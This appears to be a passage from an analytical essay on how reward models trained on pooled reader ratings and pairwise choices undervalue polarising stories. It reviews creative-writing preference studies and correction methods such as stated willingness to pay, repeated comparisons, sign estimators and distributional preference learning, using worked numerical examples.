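Sathya and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 and 0.006, but these test whether their correlations differ from zero. If real ratings are about as lopsided as in this example, −0.57 is a fairer baseline, and roughly a quarter of such studies would find a correlation of −0.7 or stronger by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that middling stories divide readers more than good ones do.

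Differences in how people use the scale also add to the spread. If half the readers habitually rate stories one point too high and half one point too low, a story that everyone enjoys equally has a standard deviation of 1. Correcting for such habits requires many ratings per person, but here each person rated only one story. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether a reader who loved the surreal heist story would love another surreal story.

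A wide spread of ratings also doesn't mean that readers fall into two camps. The single bell curve in the first row of the table has the same standard deviation as two equal camps that give ratings of about 2.2 and 5.8. Ten readers are too few to estimate the size of a camp. If three of the ten love a story, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. That range includes both the 18% of enthusiasts that P needs under average utility and the 50% it needs in a majority vote.

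After annotators answered the detailed questions, creativity ratings rose by 0.30 for clinical stories and fell by 0.21 for melancholic ones. The scoring function g, which describes how annotators turn a story into a rating, may therefore depend on what they have to do before giving that rating.

### How often readers agree

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected choices instead of ratings, and many more from each person. Each of the 60 hired readers saw 100 pairs of extracts of about 150 words and chose one from each pair. The extracts came from old and modern fiction, poetry and amateur stories, and in 600 of the 2,000 pairs a language model had written one of the two. Three readers judged each pair.

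Readers agreed only slightly, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If readers seldom answered "unsure", two of them agreed about a pair roughly 57% of the time. One would expect the same agreement if the public split about 69 to 31 on every pair, which is close to P's split against C.

But the same split could come from identical readers who each follow a mild preference 69% of the time. Recording many choices from each reader can distinguish the two explanations. A model that makes the same prediction for every reader could be right about at most roughly 69% of individual choices here. A personalized model that reliably exceeded this limit would show that readers' tastes differ in a lasting way.

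The best personal models in *LiteraryTaste* seem to beat the limit, but this result doesn't establish that personal taste does. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model on 90 of each reader's choices and predicted 75.8% of the remaining ten. They tested each model on those ten choices after each of ten passes through the training data, then reported the best result. Someone who guessed at random ten times and kept the best score would get about 74%. The true inflation is smaller than in that example because successive passes make similar predictions.

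Their simpler models did not involve this selection. A logistic regression trained on a single reader's choices predicted about 62% of that reader's other choices, while one trained on all readers' choices predicted 55%. The joint model's inputs also included each reader's answers to a survey about reading habits, but in a linear model those answers can't change which kinds of text it scores higher. This comparison is evidence of lasting differences in taste.

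A third kind of model weakens that support. It used mostly the same weights for everyone and adjusted them slightly according to the survey answers. It also predicted 62% of choices, and 63% for readers outside its training data. A well-fitted model of what people in general like was therefore as useful for prediction as 90 of a reader's own choices. Readers clearly disagree, but it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from stable taste.

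Chung and colleagues also trained models to predict the majority choice of each panel of three, and these reached 67.7% accuracy. This figure and the 75.8% for personal models measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that personal models work better. If every pair split the public 69 to 31, even a perfect predictor of what most people prefer would match a panel of three only about 77% of the time.

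### Whether readers form camps

Chung and colleagues had a language model score every extract on 13 qualities, such as suspense, dialogue and sensory imagery. They then used each reader's choices to estimate how much each quality mattered to that person, and sorted the 60 readers into ten groups with a clustering method. Most readers had mild tastes. The smaller groups had stronger ones, and one reader, who formed a group alone, liked dialogue far more than any other group did. The four smallest groups contained only six readers in total.

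Pairwise choices penalize P when a few readers have strong preferences and many have mild ones. But a large weight could again reflect consistent choices rather than strong feelings. Estimating 13 weights from 100 choices would also produce some extreme values by chance.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for types of reader across five existing datasets:

| Texts | Readers | Group that most readers fell into |
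|---|---|---|
| 122 short film synopses | 68 business students | First |
| 1,056 short narratives | 10 crowd workers | First |
| 65 stories from one prompt | 10 writing students | Mixed |
| 180 longer film synopses | 6 literary experts | Second |
| 48 stories, 12 of them from *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | Second |

The researchers computed 17 features of each text, including sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. A clustering algorithm then divided the 101 readers into two groups based on these contributions. Readability and sentence structure mattered most for the first group, while the variety of themes, the rhythm of sentences and the handling of sentiment mattered more for the second.

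The groups match readers' backgrounds well, even though the algorithm had no information about those backgrounds. But the groups match the datasets equally well, and no dataset in the table has both critics and lay readers judging the same texts. A feature can help predict choices only if it varies among the texts on offer, so people with identical tastes could end up in different groups because they read different texts. As in the studies of images and music, the method would also have divided readers whose tastes formed a single group, although the researchers used standard checks to choose two groups.

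Readers with opposite tastes can also end up in the same group, so the groups are not camps in the sense that matters for P. A reader's profile records how much each feature contributed to their choices, but not whether they preferred more or less of it. If one reader always chose the text with longer sentences and another always chose the one with shorter sentences, they would get the same profile despite disagreeing about every pair. Marco and colleagues therefore provide evidence about which qualities readers attend to, but little about whether the same story delights one group and annoys the other.

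The data also don't show how strongly readers liked each text, because the researchers rescaled each reader's scores, as relative utilitarianism does, and then kept only which text scored higher. The sizes of the groups can't be generalized to the public either, because they depend on whom the original researchers recruited.

### Votes and expert verdicts as training labels

A reward model for fiction can approximate average utility only as well as its labels do. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. In each of its 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, the story with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the gap between the two had to be at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that more time online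 could not explain its lead. *LitBench* also balances the lengths, because the longer story had been winning 65% of the time.

An upvote comes from someone who chose to open a story and then to vote for it. A reader who gives up after a paragraph usually leaves no trace, much like the readers who could put P down without losing anything. (Reddit also has a downvote button, so some dislike may count.) To see how this differs from a mean over all readers, suppose that 100 people open both P and C. All 30 of P's enthusiasts upvote it, and those who dislike it don't vote. C mildly pleases all 100 readers, and a share v of them upvote it. C then gets 100 × v votes, so P wins if v is below 30%.

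In general, a polarizing story needs a share of enthusiasts equal to v, the rate at which mild pleasure leads to a vote. If v is 10%, the story needs only 10% enthusiasts, fewer than the 18% that average utility requires, so the labels favour polarizing stories too much. If v is 50%, the labels favour compromises too much. Nobody has measured v for these stories.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry. This doesn't suggest that the votes reward blandness. But they caution that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

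Reward models can learn these labels fairly well. The best Bradley-Terry model agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best language model without special training. Ready-made reward models do much worse on the writing benchmark in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts written by language models. The researchers had removed bad grammar, factual errors and other objective faults from the texts. Experts graded each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Four standard reward models picked the experts' preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average.

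Two of the four models have almost identical rows of English results, probably because of a copying error, but leaving out both rows raises the average only to 54.7%. Another of the four was built for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is unsurprising. A model that writes out its reasoning before judging scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two similar models scored between 50% and 63%. In *LitBench*, training a model to reason first lowered its accuracy. Reasoning before judging therefore does not reliably improve accuracy.

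The benchmark doesn't test how reward models treat divided opinion. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three experts preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. If 70% of experts preferred C to P, a panel of three would have a majority for C 78% of the time, and the benchmark would count C as simply the better text. The low scores do suggest that a developer who applies a general-purpose reward model to fiction may not be maximizing pooled taste at all. The errors derived for P and C depend on the model having learned its readers' judgements, as the model trained on Reddit votes largely had.

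### Steps with and without direct evidence

Of the steps that lead from divided taste to a penalty on P, these studies support some much better than others:

| Step | Evidence from creative writing |
|---|---|
| Readers disagree about which text is better | Strong: two readers agreed about 57% of the time in the data of Chung and colleagues |
| The same readers keep the same tastes | Suggestive, because personal models did not clearly beat shared ones |
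| Enthusiasts gain more than other readers lose | Not measured |
| Ratings or choices hide that difference | Derived from the formulas, but not checked against a separate measure of enjoyment |
| A reward model learns pooled judgements | Good when trained on such judgements, as in the work of Fein and colleagues |
| Maximizing the reward makes divisive stories rarer | Not tested by these studies |

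Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the third row. For the last row, the closest experiment is Fein and colleagues' check of their reward model. They had two OpenAI models generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair. Readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a small margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 drafts. The drafts may have been much alike, a model trained on Reddit votes may transfer poorly to machine-written stories, or readers may have been split. The overall percentages can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the top stories divided readers less than the others.

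Chung and colleagues mention averaged preferences as a reported cause of sameness in machine-written stories, but their experiments don't test this. Marco and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human preferences lowered a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%. That measure depends on how much of a text one can piece together from snippets on the web. A story's score doesn't determine whether it divides readers, so the drop does not show that divisive stories became rarer.

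Researchers could test this directly by training a story generator on pooled choices and asking the same readers to rate several stories it wrote before and after training. They would need to compare the spread of ratings between stories with similar averages, because ratings near the top mark have less room to vary.

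## Ways to record intensity and disagreement

Anonymous choices can't show how strongly readers feel, so a developer who wants to know whether P should beat C has to collect more data or make an assumption about how readers' tastes are distributed.

### Asking what a preference is worth

Whitfill and Slocum simply asked. Their labelers saw two chatbot answers, chose the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The developer then fits a reward by minimizing

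sum over judgements of (r(A) − r(B) − w)²,

where w is the amount the labeler would pay for A over B, with a minus sign if they prefer B. The best-fitting gap for a single pair is the mean of the stated amounts. If P's enthusiasts would each pay 9 units to read it instead of C, and the others would each pay 2 units to read C instead, the mean is 1.3 in P's favour, and P wins.

If readers accurately report how much they prefer one story to another, the result also doesn't depend on which pairs the developer compares most often. The reported amount for any pair, averaged over readers, is the difference between the two stories' average utilities, so one reward per story can fit every pair exactly.

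The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgements by five labelers, who reported that stating an amount made each item take about 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That figure is hard to interpret because only the first model was trained to minimize this kind of error. It would have some advantage even if the amounts were mostly noise, since it learns their typical size.

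Another of their experiments is more convincing. Labelers judged answers to three prompts, then chose between two whole models that differed only on those prompts. In 90% of 401 trials, a method that used the stated amounts picked the model the labeler preferred, compared with 83% for a method that used only choices. A person's amounts therefore add up fairly well to that person's overall preference.

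For P and C, however, the developer has to add amounts across people. Whitfill and Slocum's theory covers only how the model developer would trade a better answer to one prompt against a better answer to another. Each pair in their training data has only one labeler, so the data can't show whether a few people would pay a lot for a text that most people dislike. The texts are also ordinary chatbot answers. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts picked the preferred answer 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained on choices. Labelers would presumably pay little for style in a chatbot's answer, which would explain the difference, but readers of fiction might pay much more for it.

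Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest, removes differences in how strongly labelers feel in general, which could reverse P's win. If P's enthusiasts feel twice as strongly as other readers about all fiction, the division halves their 9 units relative to the others' 2. P's lead of 1.3 becomes 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.05, and C narrowly wins. Without the division, income can affect the result. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the enthusiasts as to the others, they will offer half as many dollars for the same enjoyment, and C again wins by 0.05.

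The labelers paid nothing, so a fan could have named any sum. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which real and hypothetical amounts were similar, and they mention giving each person a fixed budget as a possible improvement. A fan who spent heavily on P would then have less for other stories. But a fixed budget gives every reader the same total influence, which is another way of removing differences in intensity.

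### Asking the same reader again

A developer can learn about intensity without asking for a number, by having the same reader compare the same two stories several times. If a reader chooses P with probability p, the Bradley-Terry model implies

L = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p)).

At β = 0.1, an enthusiast who chooses P about 71% of the time has L = 9, and another reader who chooses it 45% of the time has L = −2. The developer calculates L for each reader before averaging, so the curve no longer distorts the average.

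A developer sees only a few choices from each reader. Aiyer and Shao show that d comparisons per reader reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to the d-th power, and nothing else about how p varies between readers. Two comparisons per reader are not enough to determine whether readers value P or C more on average. At β = 1, the original readers choose P 38% of the time, and 31% of them choose it twice in a row. Both figures are the same in a population where 44.8% of readers value P 1.6 units more than C and the rest value C 3.9 units more than P. On average, the original readers value P 1.3 units more than C, while readers in the other population value it 1.4 units less.

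More comparisons narrow the range of populations that fit the data. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods gives a reader who chooses P in W of d comparisons the score

(1/β) × (H(W) − H(d − W)),

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. The average of this score differs from the true L by an error that shrinks geometrically as d grows. To detect a gap of Δ between two average utilities, the number of comparisons per reader therefore only has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), so halving the gap adds a fixed number of comparisons. They prove that no method can do better than this rate. A more obvious method, which estimates each reader's L by maximum likelihood within its possible range and averages the results, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ².

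The rate leaves out a constant that depends heavily on β. With the score above and unlimited readers, P overtakes C only after this many comparisons each:

| β | How often an enthusiast chooses C | Comparisons per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 91 | 5 |
| 1 | Once in 8,100 | 60 |
| 2 | Once in 66 million | About 6,350 |

As before, very consistent readers reveal little about how strongly they feel, because they almost never choose the story they like less.

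Aiyer and Shao also describe a way to keep the average number of comparisons small. After each comparison, the developer decides at random whether to ask that reader for another, and gives later answers more weight to make up for the readers who stopped earlier. The expected number of comparisons per reader then stays constant however small the gap is. In one set of simulations, this average never exceeded 2.24, although a few readers still had to make many more. The number of readers must still grow roughly as 1/Δ², and the developer must know β, which the method assumes is the same for everyone.

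The method also assumes that each comparison is independent of the earlier ones. That may be reasonable for faint sounds or nearly identical colours, but someone who has just read two stories will remember which they chose. If every reader repeated their first answer, the score would depend only on that answer. With β = 1 and 60 comparisons, C would appear to lead by 1.1 units, although P actually leads by 1.3. Waiting several months between comparisons might help, but some readers' tastes might change in that time.

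Using new stories each time avoids the problem of memory, but combining different stories in one win rate underestimates how much the reader likes them, just as combining different readers does. Suppose a reader values half of a model's surreal stories 9 units more than its plain ones and the other half 2 units less, for an average difference of 3.5. At β = 1, this reader picks the surreal story 56% of the time, which the formula converts to a difference of only 0.24. Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated choices, some based on votes from a chatbot leaderboard, so no one has yet shown that people can make the independent repeated choices these methods need.

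### Linking two judgements

Shirali and colleagues need only two judgements from each person, and the judgements can be about different pairs of texts. Their correction starts from an approximation of P's win rate. If β = 1 and m is the mean of L, expanding σ around m gives

win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × variance of L.

The first-order term disappears because readers' deviations from the mean m cancel out. The second derivative σ″ has the opposite sign to m, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards one half. A developer who knows the variance can allow for this.

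A developer can estimate the variance from two judgements by the same reader. Let a be the probability that a randomly chosen reader would pick P twice, and b the probability that they would pick P and then C. Then a + b is P's win rate, and a − (a + b)² is the variance of readers' probabilities of choosing P. Dividing this by the square of the slope σ′(m) gives an approximate variance of L. To avoid asking anyone the same question twice, the developer trains a model to predict pairs of judgements by the same person, then gives it the same pair of texts twice. The estimate depends on how well this model generalizes.

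The correction works well for story Q, which half of readers value at 8 and half at −4. It helps less with P. Taking the solution nearest zero and converting back to units of utility gives:

| Comparison | True average lead | Fitted lead, ordinary method | Fitted lead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q over C, β = 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| P over C, β = 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| P over C, β = 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

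In the last row, the correction makes the error worse. The developer can infer from the variance that disagreement has narrowed a lead, but not that the wrong story is ahead. That depends on which group feels more strongly, which two judgements per reader can't determine, as the two populations with identical win rates showed. At β = 1 the approximation fails altogether, predicting a win rate of −44% from P's true mean and variance.

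The correction can still change the order of works in a larger pool, where each work's reward depends on many comparisons. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equal groups whose favourite responses lay at different points on a circle. Ordinary training favoured responses near the middle group's favourite, while average utility was highest near the other two groups' favourites. The corrected method shifted towards those two. Multiplying the correction by a number above 1 improved the result further, but the derivation does not justify this step or show how large the number should be.

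With much more information about readers, a developer can recover average utility exactly. Shirali and colleagues consider a panel with one member of each type of reader, who all judge every pair, and train only on the pairs where the panel is unanimous. Suppose a panel of ten has three of P's enthusiasts and seven other readers. At β = 1, the odds of a unanimous vote for P against a unanimous vote for C are

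exp(3 × 9 − 7 × 2) = exp(13), or about 442,000 to 1.

The exponent is the panel's total difference in utility, so the right story wins more of the unanimous votes. But the panel would unanimously choose P only about once in 2.9 million votes, because the other seven readers would all have to choose the story they like less. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of reader, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly and finds the right answer must ignore every pair on which the panel disagrees. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results. That uses all the data, but the developer has to know each reader's type and decide whether readers' utilities are comparable.

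### Counting wrong predictions

The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues requires no extra information from readers. Ordinary reward fitting chooses rewards to match the proportion of readers who pick each story, while the sign estimator chooses the rewards that mispredict the fewest recorded choices. If story A has a higher reward than story B, each choice of B over A counts as one error, however far apart their rewards are.

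This recovers the order of average utilities if readers' departures from the average are symmetric. As shown earlier, a majority then chooses the work with the higher average in every pair. Ranking works by average utility therefore agrees with every majority, and no other ranking makes fewer errors.

Symmetry is a weaker assumption than the one that makes ordinary reward fitting safe in a pool, because it allows some works to divide readers more than others. The sign estimator would correctly rank story Q above C even in the pool where Q had the lower Borda count. At β = 1, however, this ranking avoids only about 6 errors per 1,000 comparisons of the two.

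P's utilities are not symmetric. At β = 1, C wins 62% of its comparisons with P. Ranking C first therefore produces fewer errors, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as ordinary fitting. The sign estimator also fails on the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues in which 30% of people value an option at −10. People choose that option 51% of the time, so both methods rank it higher despite its negative average utility.

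In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of average utilities, which is not enough for training with a KL penalty. If utility is a weighted sum of a text's features and the compared texts vary enough, it also recovers the relative weights, leaving only one overall multiplier unknown. But halving the estimation error then takes about eight times as many comparisons. The count of wrong predictions also changes in jumps, so the developer must replace it with a smooth approximation during training.

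Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model real Americans' survey answers and had it estimate how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. They then fitted a vector of feature weights to each simulated person and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. The ordinary method's estimate was 63 degrees away from that average, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees away. The ordinary method ranked about 12% of pairs incorrectly, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The researchers didn't force the simulated tastes to be symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. However, the simulated people's probabilities of choosing an answer differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, whereas P's enthusiasts and its other readers differ by 88 points at β = 1.

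### Giving each story a spread

*Distributional preference learning*, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates how much readers disagree about each text. In the simpler version, the model gives every text a mean μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single reward. It assumes that the utilities of A and B are independent draws from two bell curves, so

probability that A beats B = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

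The loss for a recorded choice of A is the negative logarithm of this probability. A second version replaces each bell curve with a list of probabilities over evenly spaced utilities, so the distribution can be lopsided or have two peaks.

The method needs no information about who made each choice, because a story's results against weak and strong rivals depend on its spread. Suppose a story has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. It beats a rival worth −3 to everybody 69% of the time and one worth 7 to everybody 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, those figures would be 99% and 1%. The method correctly gave a high variance to the works that divided the two groups in the simulation Siththaranjan and colleagues used to test the Borda result.

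However, it does not solve the problem of P and C. A bell curve is symmetric, so if those are the only two stories, P's fitted mean is below C's whenever P wins less than half of the comparisons. The second version can represent P's lopsided distribution, but it can't measure how much the enthusiasts enjoy P unless the pool contains rivals they value nearly as highly. If no rival is worth more than 4 to them and they always choose what they like best, they make the same choices whether they value P at 5 or at 10.

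The assumption of independence can also hide disagreement. For example, a pool of surreal stories might all appeal to the same 30% of readers. If readers still agreed about which stories were better, their choices would be consistent and the fitted spreads would be close to zero, even though 70% of readers disliked every story. The model detects disagreement about how to rank the stories, which may be much less than disagreement about how enjoyable they are.

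Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the disagreement in a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

r² is the share of the variation in utility that the text explains, and hidden context explains the rest. In a pool containing only P and C, the true means have a variance of 0.42 and the average of s² is 12.7, so r² is only 0.03 and almost all the variation comes from who is reading.

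The researchers calculated r² for a set of chatbot answers that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which was which. The second version of the model gave lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so r² values are comparable only within one version. A low r² for fiction would not prove that readers have different tastes, because in this model readers who choose inconsistently also increase the fitted spread.

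### Low quantiles and high quantiles

Once each text has a distribution, the developer can score it by something other than its mean. For a bell curve, the quantile at 1% is

μ − 2.33 × s,

so a developer who maximizes it subtracts a penalty in proportion to how much readers disagree. The quantile at 99% is μ + 2.33 × s, which rewards disagreement by the same amount. Even if the model knew P's true mean and standard deviation, the choice of quantile would decide the winner:

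| Score | P | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile of a fitted bell curve | −9.4 | 1 |
| 1% quantile of readers' actual utilities | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 1 |
| 99% quantile of readers' actual utilities | 10 | 1 |
| 99% quantile of a fitted bell curve | 14.0 | 1 |

The bell curve exaggerates both extremes, since no reader values P below −1 or above 10. But C still scores higher on a low quantile of the actual utilities, because a low quantile leaves out the 30% of readers who love P. Rating scales and pairwise choices penalize P because they don't record how much its enthusiasts enjoy it, whereas a developer who scores by a low quantile penalizes it on purpose.

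Ranking by a high quantile can lead to the opposite mistake. If 2% of readers value a story at 10 and the other 98% value it at −10, its 99% quantile is 10, so it ranks above C even though its average utility is −9.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the 1% quantile for safety, where disagreement between judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can reveal an answer that is useful but dangerous. This reasoning does not generally apply to taste. If seven in ten readers find a story slightly tedious, their dislike is not evidence that it will harm the other three. Readers who dislike a story can often stop reading or choose another, whereas dangerous instructions may harm someone who never saw the conversation.

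It does carry over to stories that a minority find deeply upsetting. The upsetting story in the reversed example, which pairwise choices wrongly favoured, has an actual 1% quantile of −10, compared with −1 for P. A developer could exclude stories whose 1% quantile is below −5, say, and rank the rest by their mean. This rule would exclude the upsetting story but keep P. It would not work with a fitted bell curve, which puts both stories' 1% quantiles below −9.

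The developer would still need a reliable estimate of each mean, which choices alone don't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the texts with unusually high variance to see what people disagree about. The developer could also ask readers of those texts how much they would pay for them, or ask them to rate the texts on a wide scale. Collecting intensities only where the model finds disagreement would take much less work than collecting them for every story, but it would miss stories whose admirers also love most of the competing stories.
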